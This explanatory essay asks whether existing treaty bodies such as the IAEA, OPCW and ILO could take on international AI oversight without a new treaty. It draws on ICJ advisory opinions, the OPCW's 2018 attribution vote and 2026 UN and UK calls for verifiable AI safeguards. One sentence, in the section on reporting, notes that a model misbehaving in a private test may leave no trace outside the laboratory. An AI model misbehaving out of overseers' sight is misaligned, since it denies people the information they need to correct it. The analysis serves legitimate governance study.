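# Can existing treaty bodies take on AI oversight without a new treaty?

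## What treaty bodies do and what AI oversight would ask of them

A treaty body is an organization or permanent organ that states create by treaty to carry out that treaty. The best known employ inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments do not turn nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visits chemical plants to check that nobody is making poison gas. Others write the rules for airliners and ships, or collect reports of disease outbreaks. The treaties that founded all these bodies date from the 1940s to the 1990s, and none mentions artificial intelligence.

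Several of these organizations have since taken on work that their founding documents don't mention. Whether they could do so again for AI is an open question, and the work could take two forms. An inspectorate that already monitors chemical weapons might also monitor AI that helps people make them. Or an existing body might supervise frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever people use them for. Both options are attractive because they could be faster than a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, then another four years to go from its first signatures in 1993 to its entry into force in 1997.

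Much of the writing on international AI governance looks at new agencies rather than existing ones. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for new agencies. It distinguishes these from the more modest approaches of applying existing international law to AI and adapting existing institutions to cover it. The review acknowledges that strong trends in world politics push states towards the modest options.

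### The calls of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), which also described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. Two months later, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that such a framework needs "credible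 and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aviation and nuclear energy each have a treaty body with auditors or inspectors. For AI the UN has so far built a scientific panel, which provides evidence, and a Global Dialogue, which provides a forum for discussion. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall in his successor's term.

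Britain is pursuing its own text through the G20, the group of large economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems; his office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The checks would start from a weak base. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for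 global action* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. The G20 also has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or inspectors, so another body would have to carry out the checks.

### The parts of a treaty organization

Every treaty organization is founded by a treaty, called its constituent instrument, that lists its purposes, organs and powers. The IAEA's is its 1956 Statute, and the OPCW's is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both bans the weapons and sets up the inspectorate. An organization's mandate is the tasks it may lawfully perform under its constituent instrument.

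All the members meet in a plenary conference, usually once a year, with one vote each. The IAEA calls it the General Conference and the OPCW the Conference of the States Parties. The plenary approves the budget and elects at least part of a smaller executive board, which meets several times a year and handles urgent business, including suspected breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41. At the IAEA, the Board does most of the governing, while at the OPCW the Conference is the principal organ and the Council answers to it. Which organ to ask about adding a task therefore depends on the treaty body.

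Board seats also reflect each body's original purpose. The IAEA reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the OPCW reserves them for states with large chemical industries in their region. A board that took on AI would keep that membership. The United States and China sit on both boards, which reduces the mismatch, but a country with strong AI laboratories and few chemical plants might not have a seat on the OPCW's board.

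The secretariat sits below the board and consists of a director-general and permanent staff, including inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. The staff rely on a national authority in each member state, which collects declarations from companies and accompanies the inspectors. One office can serve more than one treaty. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* describes how Australia's Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles both nuclear and chemical obligations. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025 with 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, is a separate advisory body with no explicit verification mandate and no connection to the safeguards office. A host body, meaning an existing organization that takes on AI oversight in addition to its original work, would face this gap in many countries.

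Members pay for this work through assessed dues, on scales based on the UN's. In both the IAEA and the OPCW, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote. Dues matter when a body considers a new mandate because a new task costs money, and a majority may agree that the task is lawful but still decline to fund it.

"Treaty body" also has a narrower sense. In UN usage it often means only the ten committees that monitor the human rights treaties. The Human Rights Committee, for instance, has eighteen independent experts who read periodic reports from the states that joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, question their delegations and publish recommendations. These committees have no executive board or dues of their own, and only one, a subcommittee that visits prisons to prevent torture, has a general right to enter places of detention. *International AI Institutions*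 instead separates formal organizations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), from treaty bodies or secretariats with a more limited mandate, such as the small unit in Geneva that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The broad sense, which includes all of these, is more useful for AI because a proposal might reasonably pick any of them as a host.

### The ladder of oversight

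Oversight here means any continuing international supervision, however light. Verification is the demanding kind, in which someone other than the inspected party checks whether that party is keeping a commitment. The forms of oversight can be ranked by how much they require of a state.

| Rung | What a state must give | Existing case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Nothing | IAEA safety standards, which members are mostly free to ignore |
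| Reporting | Information, on a fixed schedule | Yearly declarations to the OPCW about the chemical industry |
| Incident notification | Information, quickly and at a bad moment | Reports to the WHO within 24 hours of judging an outbreak a possible international emergency |
| Peer review or audit | Information, and entry on agreed terms | Audits of national aviation authorities by the International Civil Aviation Organization |
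| On-site inspection | Entry to its territory and its companies' premises | IAEA inspections of nuclear plants, OPCW inspections of chemical plants |

Most of what Guterres listed in Bridgetown sits low on this ladder. His elements, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) from the UN's news service, include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, and basic transparency requirements. Governments could agree to the standards and testing methods without admitting inspectors. "Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" sits higher, but how high depends on details that nobody has yet settled, above all whether evaluators would have a right of access or need an invitation.

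Reporting and notification are harder for AI than the table suggests, because companies hold the relevant information and their governments may not know it. A chemical declaration covers tonnages of listed substances, whereas an AI declaration might cover the computing power used to train a model or how the model behaved in a safety test, both of which developers treat as commercial secrets. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another. Openness about near misses would surely be harder to achieve, because a model that misbehaves in a private test may leave no trace outside the laboratory, whereas outsiders can often detect a disease outbreak that a government does not report. A state could promise to report such events only if its own law required companies to tell it first.

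Auditing an AI model might be easier than auditing a reactor in one respect, because an evaluator can test many of the model's properties remotely. The developer still has to grant access, perhaps to a model it has not released.

Treaty bodies use on-site inspection when a party stands to gain by cheating. The Lowy Institute article gives the example of an agreement that caps the computing power a developer may spend on training a new model. If signatories can't confirm that everyone is keeping to the cap, each has reason to assume the others are cheating and to cheat too. Guterres made a similar point in September, saying that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Lowy article argues that a country with frontier laboratories makes a poor verifier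 because it could go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. This partly supports using an international secretariat, but international inspectors have nationalities too, and both the IAEA and the OPCW let states refuse individual inspectors.

Treaties bind states and seldom bind companies directly, so inspectors can enter a private plant because its government has promised access and has a domestic law to enforce it. Much of the OPCW's value comes from having 193 member states, because chemical plants can be built almost anywhere. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lies in two countries and a limited number of companies. Inspecting the most capable models would therefore depend more on the consent of the United States and China than on broad membership.

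### High-consequence domains

States have climbed this ladder mainly in high-consequence domains, where a single failure or act of misuse can kill a great many people or spread harm across borders before anyone can stop it. These domains include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, aviation, and shipping. Frontier AI also belongs on the list if its developers' warnings are even roughly right.

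The danger of a technology does not by itself determine how much oversight states will accept. They accepted on-site inspection for nuclear material and chemicals. For aviation they accepted audits, mostly of governments, though crashes rarely do damage across borders. For biological weapons, arguably the most frightening of these, they agreed to a ban in 1972 but have no inspectorate. Six years of talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Biology is probably the closest parallel to AI, since the same equipment and knowledge serve both medicine and weapons, and there is no bulky material to count.

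### What "without a new treaty" means

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an amendment to the IAEA's Statute is a treaty, and so is a protocol. A companion convention of 1986 extends the definition to agreements between states and international organizations. These include safeguards agreements, in which a state accepts the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspection for its nuclear material.

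The question can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, an existing body takes up AI oversight under the consent its members gave when they joined, and no state has to sign, ratify or accept anything new. On the loose reading, states may consent to something new, including a further treaty, as long as they give the job to an existing organization. The classic example of the loose reading is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a new treaty that assigned verification to the IAEA, which had already been running for a decade.

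| Route | New consent from states? | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organ reads the existing text more broadly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plenary or board votes, using a power it already has | No, even from members who lose the vote | Yes | Yes |
| Tacit acceptance: a rule change binds every party that does not object by a deadline | Silence is enough | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| The Security Council orders it | No, UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions | Yes | Yes |
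| Amendment of the constituent instrument | Yes, from as many members as the instrument requires | No | Yes |
| Protocol or safeguards agreement | Yes, from each state that joins | No | Yes |
| New treaty that uses an existing body | Yes | No | Yes |
| New treaty with a new agency | Yes | No | No |

In 1996, negotiators in Geneva could not agree by consensus on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The Lowy Institute article presents this as a model for AI. However, the test ban has never entered into force, because all 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first and several have not. A preparatory commission still runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, 21 of them in Australia, under a decision by the states that signed. The stations work well and detect explosions, but the commission cannot send inspectors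 to the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect.

The test ban also suggests how the two readings relate to the ladder. An organization can often issue standards or invite reports under powers it already has, because a state gives up only what it chooses to hand over. But except in the rare case of a Security Council order, states have nearly always insisted on agreeing in writing before an organization can enter a company's premises. How far a body can go beyond standards and reports toward such entry by reading its existing text generously is a matter of treaty interpretation.

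## When interpretation can enlarge a mandate

An argument over a mandate usually starts when someone tries to apply an old treaty to a new problem. The secretariat or a group of members argues that the organization already has the power it needs, and other members reply that they never agreed to that. Lawyers on both sides draw on four ideas, often together.

Under the principle of speciality, an international organization has only the powers its members gave it for its stated purposes, whereas a state may act on any subject unless international law forbids it. The International Court of Justice gave the usual formulation in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion requested by the WHO. It wrote that organizations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence", and that the limits of their powers depend on the common interests that states entrusted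 them to promote.

Implied powers are those an organization needs to perform the tasks listed in its constituent instrument, though the instrument does not list the powers themselves. In 1926, in a dispute over night work in bakeries, the Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice, allowed the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, to regulate the work of employers themselves where that was necessary to protect their employees. An implied power extends an organization's means but not its purposes. An inspectorate that checks chemical plants can surely buy AI software to sort the plants' declarations, but checking the company that makes the software would be a new purpose and would need a different argument.

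Subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do under a treaty after concluding it, is evidence of what the treaty means but does not itself confer power. An act is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", if the law did not allow it. This can happen because the whole organization lacks power over the subject, or because the organization has the power but the wrong organ used it. The two faults differ in seriousness.

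### How lawyers read a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, set out the rules for interpreting treaties. Courts also apply these rules to older treaties, such as the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute, because they regard both articles as customary law.

Article 31 requires the interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving the words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Together with the context, the interpreter must take into account:

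- any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means (paragraph 3(a));
- any later practice in applying it "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation" (paragraph 3(b));
- any other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties (paragraph 3(c)).

Article 32 allows interpreters to use supplementary means, chiefly the drafting history, to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. These means can settle the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. This puts a government at a disadvantage if its best argument is that the negotiators never had the new task in mind, because interpreters turn to the drafting history only after applying Article 31, and often only for confirmation.

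Constituent instruments are treaties, so the usual rules of treaty interpretation apply, but they also create institutions that have to function for decades. The 1996 opinion therefore gives special attention to the organization's nature, its objectives, what it needs to work effectively, and its own practice. Counting the organization's practice is a significant concession, because a secretariat or a majority can create it without the agreement of every member.

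The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, addresses this difficulty in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). Conclusion 12 confirms that Articles 31 and 32 apply to the treaties that establish international organizations, subject to any special rules of the organization. An organization's record may reveal an agreement among its member states, which counts under Article 31. Or it may show only how the organization has behaved, which can still contribute to the interpretation but does not prove that the members agree. During the drafting, one Commission member welcomed the addition of the words "of the parties" because they made the line between the practice of states and that of organizations clearer.

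Other conclusions limit how far interpretation can go. The Commission presumes that parties who act under a treaty mean to interpret it, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty. When parties meet under a treaty that has no organization, as at the review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention, their decision counts as an agreement on interpretation only if they agree in substance, whatever procedure they used. When a committee of independent experts interprets a treaty, the Commission does not presume that a state accepts the interpretation by staying silent.

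### Reparation for Injuries, 1949

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could demand compensation from a state responsible for an injury to one of its agents. It asked separately about damage to the UN itself and damage to the victim or the victim's family. No article of the Charter covers either kind of claim.

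In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice reasoned that the UN must be able to hold rights against its members, because they had given it organs and special tasks and had promised to assist it. The Court added that the UN must also be able to bring claims, since it could not do its work if every claim needed joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. On this basis, the judges unanimously held that the UN could claim for its own losses.

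The UN's right to claim for the victim's losses was harder to establish, because a government traditionally claims on behalf of its own nationals. The Court relied on implied powers, which the UN has "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The UN sends agents to dangerous places, and an agent's own government may be unable or unwilling to claim for them. An agent who had to rely on that government for protection might also lose some independence from it. The Assembly had unanimously agreed that agents needed protection, and the Court upheld the UN's power to make such claims by eleven votes to four.

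Green Hackworth, the American judge, dissented on this part. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied," he wrote, and he thought implied powers had to flow from a power that the Charter expressly grants. The majority instead asked what the UN's functions required, a looser test that has prevailed. The resulting power was modest, because the court was asked about a case in which a state had already broken an obligation to the UN. The opinion gave the UN a way to enforce that existing duty and placed no new duty on states.

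### Certain Expenses, 1962

The next dispute was over who had to pay for a much larger enlargement of the UN's role, peacekeeping. In 1956 the General Assembly sent an emergency force to Egypt to supervise a ceasefire after Israel, Britain and France had invaded. In 1960 the Security Council authorized military assistance to the newly independent Congo. The Charter does not provide for peacekeeping forces like these. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo, so the Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Assembly can divide among the members.

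In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected, by nine votes to five, the objectors' argument that only the Security Council may take action to keep the peace and that the General Assembly, which can only recommend, cannot make members pay for what it recommends. The Court reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for keeping the peace. The "action" the Charter reserves to the Council is coercive action, and the force in Egypt was not coercive because it entered with the Egyptian government's consent.

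The judges then held that an expense must serve one of the UN's stated purposes. When the UN does something that appears appropriate for one of them, it is presumed to have acted within its powers. If the wrong organ acted, the irregularity is internal, and the UN may still have to pay. The judges also noted that the UN has no procedure for annulling the acts of its organs. The drafters of the Charter had declined to give the Court final authority to interpret it, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

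Practice supported the result. The Assembly had set up the force in Egypt without a dissenting vote and had charged its costs to the members year after year, at first by two-thirds majorities. The Council had reaffirmed the Congo operation several times, also without a dissenting vote. Judge Percy Spender voted with the majority but objected to this use of practice. He warned that a majority that exceeds its powers often enough may in effect amend the Charter, and that a court should not treat this as evidence of what the Charter means. The judges in the right-to-strike opinion of 2026 were similarly cautious, declining to treat a majority's view as the agreement of all the parties.

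The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay despite the Court's opinion. In its 1964 session, the General Assembly avoided almost all formal votes so that it would not have to decide whether the two countries had lost their right to vote.

### The WHO's question on nuclear weapons, 1996

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary, asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Assembly made a serious argument that no health service can cope with even one nuclear explosion, so the only remedy is prevention, which requires clarity about the law.

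The Court held by eleven votes to three that it could not answer, because the question lay outside the WHO's activities. It accepted that the 22 functions listed in the WHO Constitution let the organization deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, "or of any other hazardous activity", and take preventive measures to protect people if such weapons are used. But a blast injures people in the same way whether or not the attack was lawful, and doctors must do the same things afterwards. Even the broadest function, to take "all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", had too little connection with the question. The Court also found no implied power, because the WHO did not need to pronounce on legality in order to work for health.

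The division of labour within the UN system also bears on any body that wants to extend its work. The UN has general powers, including over armaments and disarmament, while specialized agencies such as the WHO each have a sector. The International Court of Justice reasoned that if an agency could rule on a weapon merely because the weapon affects its objectives, the notion of a specialized agency would lose nearly all its meaning. The IAEA and the OPCW are not specialized agencies in this formal sense, and their founding treaties give them weapons work, so the point about disarmament has less force against them. The general worry, that almost any subject affects almost any objective, would still apply if either of them claimed AI as a whole.

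The Court also found that the WHO's resolution asking about the legality of nuclear weapons could not by itself prove an agreed practice, because some members had opposed it from the time the subject was first raised. The WHO had reported on the weapons' effects but never on their legality. Passing the resolution by the required majority did not make it valid, since correct procedure cannot authorize an act beyond an organization's powers. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, which has general powers.

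The opinion seems to leave a health agency some room to prepare for harm that AI might do to people's health, but very little room to rule on the technology itself on the basis of that risk.

### The right to strike, 1952 to 2026

The most recent of the four opinions is the most useful because it covers seventy years of institutional interpretation that was openly challenged. Convention No. 87, which the ILO's members adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association for workers and employers. Article 3 gives their organizations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". Article 10 defines their purpose as furthering and defending their members' interests, but the convention never uses the word "strike".

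Convention No. 87 is not a constituent instrument, so the case was directly about what states must do and only indirectly about what the ILO may supervise. The two questions were linked in practice, because if the Convention did not cover strikes, ILO committees had spent decades supervising something outside the treaty.

The ILO's committees moved slowly, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts. In 1952, in a case about British-ruled Jamaica and a different convention, the Committee on Freedom of Association, which examines complaints, described the right to strike as an essential part of trade union rights. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, independent specialists who review governments' reports, suggested that a ban on strikes might conflict with Convention No. 87. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles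 of freedom of association, and in 1992 it concluded that Article 3 includes recourse to strikes. Five commissions of inquiry between 1971 (Greece) and 2023 (Myanmar) took the same view.

Interpreting ILO Convention No. 87 to include a right to strike caused little controversy at first. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes a "culture of recognition" that grew up inside the organization. Employers and workers are formally represented in the ILO alongside governments, and from 1989 the employers' group openly contested the interpretation. It argued that the text contained no such right, that the drafting history excluded it, and that the Committee of Experts had no authority to interpret conventions.

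In 2012 the dispute stopped the ILO's Committee on Standards from examining any cases of non-compliance. The committee, which is part of the annual conference and has members from all three groups, chooses cases to discuss each year. That year the employers refused to discuss any that touched on strikes, and the two sides could not agree on a list. The committee has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 ever since. In 2013 the employers also argued that the ILO Constitution gives the power to interpret conventions to the International Court of Justice, so members would have to amend the constitution before a committee could have that power.

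Negotiations and a 2015 joint statement by the two sides did not settle the dispute. In November 2023 the Governing Body, the ILO's executive board, voted to ask the Court whether the Convention protects the right to strike. The workers' original proposal also asked whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find such a right and define its limits, which came closer to the question of the committee's own mandate. The Governing Body dropped that second question before the vote, and the judges declined to put it back.

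Most states that took part in the written pleadings and the October 2025 hearings supported the right. Wolters Kluwer lists Bangladesh, Belize, Costa Rica, Japan, Panama and Switzerland as opposing it. The United States, which has not ratified the Convention, filed written pleadings but withdrew them a month before the hearings.

### Text and purpose without agreed practice

On 21 May 2026 the Court upheld the right by ten votes to four. It first considered the text, reasoning that "activities" ordinarily covers any action in pursuit of an objective and so can include a strike, which is a work stoppage that workers use to press demands. The Convention expressly limits its guarantees in two places, on respect for national law and on the armed forces and police, and neither excludes strikes. The judges held that a treaty's failure to mention a subject does not necessarily exclude it. They then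 considered the Convention's purpose, finding that it guarantees freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions and that strikes are among the main tools workers have for doing so.

The judges then asked whether later practice proved that the parties agreed. Under Article 31(3)(b), practice means the parties' own official acts applying the treaty or official statements about its meaning. A supervisory committee's announcements, however often repeated, are not the parties' conduct. They matter under this heading only if states react to them, so the Court looked for reactions. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the committees' reading, but a number had occasionally challenged it over the years, and some objected or expressed reservations in the proceedings. The Court held that conflicting positions rule out a finding of agreement, and national laws and court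 decisions did not change this.

This strict rule gives an objector power over one kind of evidence. Neither decades of consistent committee statements nor a large majority of governments could outweigh a few clear objections, even if those objections were not constant.

The Court considered the same evidence again under Article 32, where the standard is lower. Supplementary practice need not show that all the parties agree, so the Court counted the majority's view as support, including a February 2015 statement in which the government members of the Governing Body linked the right to strike to freedom of association. The Court also considered the committees' statements again. It held that it may give them "great weight", the phrase it used in 2010 for the Human Rights Committee, but repeated that it has no obligation to follow such bodies. In this case, practice and committee statements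 confirmed the meaning the Court had already reached from text and purpose. Palle, in *International Labor Organization (ILO): Right to Strike*, thinks the method may influence later cases.

The Court's reasoning is open to criticism where it takes account, under Article 31(3)(c), of two widely ratified human rights treaties. These are the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which expressly protects the right to strike, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Only four parties to Convention No. 87 (Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia) belong to neither. The Court concluded that the covenants help to establish a "common understanding" among the parties, shortly after holding that the parties' practice proved no agreement. For Saint Lucia, it relied on the lack of any sign of objection, which fits poorly with the Commission's caution about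 silence. The judges' answer, roughly, was that even the states arguing against the right to strike had accepted the covenant that expressly protects it, without excluding that right.

The dissenting judges would have kept to what the states agreed in 1948. Judge Peter Tomka thought the Convention protected the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organizations but no particular form of collective action, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN world court* (2026). The dissenters' best evidence was the drafting history, in which the International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, had written in 1948 that the proposed convention related only to freedom of association and not to strikes. The majority found the drafting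 record inconclusive because most of the discussion had concerned public officials. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) reports that Tomka accused the majority of cherry-picking, and that Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted with the majority, would have given the committees only "due weight", assessed case by case.

The opinion does not define the content, scope or conditions of the right. It is not binding, although governments and courts usually treat such opinions as authoritative. A Völkerrechtsblog post argues that the employers' real complaint was about who may define and enforce the right, and that the opinion leaves them free to keep disputing this.

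### Three questions

The Court has never set out a list of criteria, but three questions explain much of what it did in these four opinions: whether the text covers the new task, whether the task is needed to fulfil the organization's or treaty's purpose, and whether any party has objected.

| Opinion | Does the text reach it? | Does the purpose need it? | Has any party objected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
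| Reparation, 1949 | No article on claims, but members had promised assistance | Yes, agents need independent protection | Not to the need for protection, on which the Assembly was unanimous | Upheld, 11–4 on victims' claims |
| Certain Expenses, 1962 | Partly, through the Assembly's powers over peace and the budget | Yes, keeping the peace is the UN's first purpose | Yes, some members refused to pay | Upheld, 9–5 |
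| WHO, 1996 | No | No, health work is the same whether or not the weapons are lawful | Yes, in the vote on the request | Refused, 11–3 |
| Right to strike, 2026 | Yes, through the word "activities" | Yes, strikes make freedom of association effective | Yes, from several parties | Upheld, 10–4 |

Objection alone did not defeat a new reading in any of these cases. It removed the strongest kind of practice from the evidence, so the new reading had to rest on the treaty's text and purpose. Those were enough in 1962 and 2026 but not in 1996. The 1949 case is different because the text had no clause on claims, and the Court relied mostly on need, which the Assembly had unanimously recognized. None of the four cases upheld a task that had no basis in the text and that members opposed. A proposal for AI oversight could easily have both problems. The IAEA's Statute, for instance, is about atomic energy,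 so it would give no textual basis for overseeing general-purpose AI.

The second question is the easiest to abuse. A new task may serve an organization's purpose without being necessary to it, and the WHO lost because of that difference. A chemical weapons inspectorate could argue fairly convincingly that it cannot do its job if it ignores software that designs nerve agents, but it would struggle to show that it needs to supervise the same software when people use it to write contracts.

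Whether interpretation can enlarge a mandate also depends on the kind of power involved. The Court upheld the UN's powers to bring a claim and to charge members for operations that had the host government's consent. Neither power let officials enter a country or a company against its government's wishes. The 2026 opinion found a duty that states had not written out, but it left the committees with persuasive authority and no new means of enforcement.

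Most disputes over mandates never reach a court. Each organ interprets its own powers first, and a state that loses a vote cannot request an advisory opinion on its own, because only authorized organs can. At the ILO, 34 years passed between the employers' first open challenge and the request for an opinion. In the meantime, the secretariat follows the majority's reading. In 2018, for example, a majority of the states voting at an OPCW conference decided, over Russia's objection, to have the secretariat identify users of chemical weapons. An outvoted state can still withhold money or cooperation, as the Soviet Union did over peacekeeping.

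## New tasks by majority vote: the chemical weapons case

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the OPCW to name those who carry out chemical attacks. In June 2018 the organization's members voted to give its secretariat that job, over the objections of Russia, China, India and 21 other states. No court has ruled on whether they had the power to do so. The secretariat has acted on the decision ever since, so its record shows what a majority can achieve in a treaty body when a powerful minority refuses to cooperate.

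### How the question reached a vote

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of military action, but reports of chemical attacks there continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission established whether chemical weapons had been used but had no authority to say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW–UN team to identify those responsible. By October 2017 the joint team had blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. It closed that November after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate (Anthony 2020, *Strengthening Global Regimes*).

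Pressure to replace it grew in the spring of 2018. Attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March, and in April an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Russia vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to restart independent investigations. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called the lack of attribution a "major gap". Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's UN ambassador, replied that only an agreement within the Security Council could legitimately fill it.

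At the end of May eleven governments asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. Some members, including India, wanted to wait for the regular conference in November, which would have left more time to build a consensus. The session opened on 26 June with 152 of the 193 members present. Britain put forward a draft that 30 other states supported. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none won more than 23 votes, as the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records. The British draft then passed by 82 votes to 24. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

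Under Article VIII(18), the Conference must seek consensus and, if that fails, wait 24 hours and then decide by two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Abstentions do not count, so the sponsors needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. Had the 26 abstaining states voted no, the draft would have failed. Russia pointed out afterwards that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but the Convention doesn't require a majority of the whole membership.

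### What the members decided

In its 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (C-SS-4/DEC.3, paragraph 10), the OPCW's Conference told the secretariat to set up "arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covers only attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission finds that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint team had not already reported. The secretariat must send its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and pass information to a separate UN body that collects evidence for criminal trials.

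Paragraph 20 applies to every member. If a state is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory and asks for help, the Director-General "can provide technical expertise to identify" the perpetrators, organisers or sponsors. The Syrian mandate needs no request from Syria, but elsewhere the OPCW may help to assign blame only if the state concerned asks.

The decision cites these parts of the Convention:

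| Provision | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Article VIII(19) | The Conference may decide any question related to the Convention that a member raises |
| Article VIII(20) | The Conference oversees implementation, acts to promote the Convention's object and purpose, and reviews compliance |
| Article VIII(35) and (36) | The Executive Council considers suspected breaches and takes grave and urgent cases to the UN |
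| Article VIII(37) | The secretariat carries out the Convention's verification measures |
| Article VIII(40) | The secretariat tells the Council about doubts over compliance that it could not resolve |
| Article IX(1) | Members consult and cooperate, directly or through the OPCW or the UN, on any matter concerning the Convention's purpose or implementation |
| Article XII(4) | The Conference brings cases of particular gravity to the General Assembly and the Security Council |
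| Verification Annex, Part XI(D), paragraph 26 | Inspectors who investigate an alleged attack report any information that might help to identify the origin of the weapons |

None of these provisions gives anyone the power to name a culprit. The legal case rests mostly on Article VIII(19) and (20) because they are so broad. The annex comes closest to covering the task. Paragraph 10 uses the annex's language in requiring the secretariat to report information on the "origin" of the weapons, but knowing where a weapon came from is only part of knowing who used it.

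### The case against the decision

Russia mainly argued that the Conference had changed the treaty without amending it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) holds that the Conference, the Executive Council and the secretariat all lack a mandate to assign responsibility for breaches, and that members could create one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. It also objects to "new commitments for States Parties" that they did not accept when they signed. Under Article XV a single negative vote defeats an amendment, so requiring one would have given Russia or Syria a veto.

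Supporters argued that attribution already fell within the Convention's scope, and Article VIII(19) allows the Conference to act on matters within that scope. They also had a good answer to the objection about new commitments, because the decision instructs only the secretariat, not states. The investigators have since asked governments for information under Article VII(7), an original clause that obliges members to cooperate with the OPCW. Russia's objection is therefore partly right, since an old duty now serves a new task, but the investigators cannot enforce that duty.

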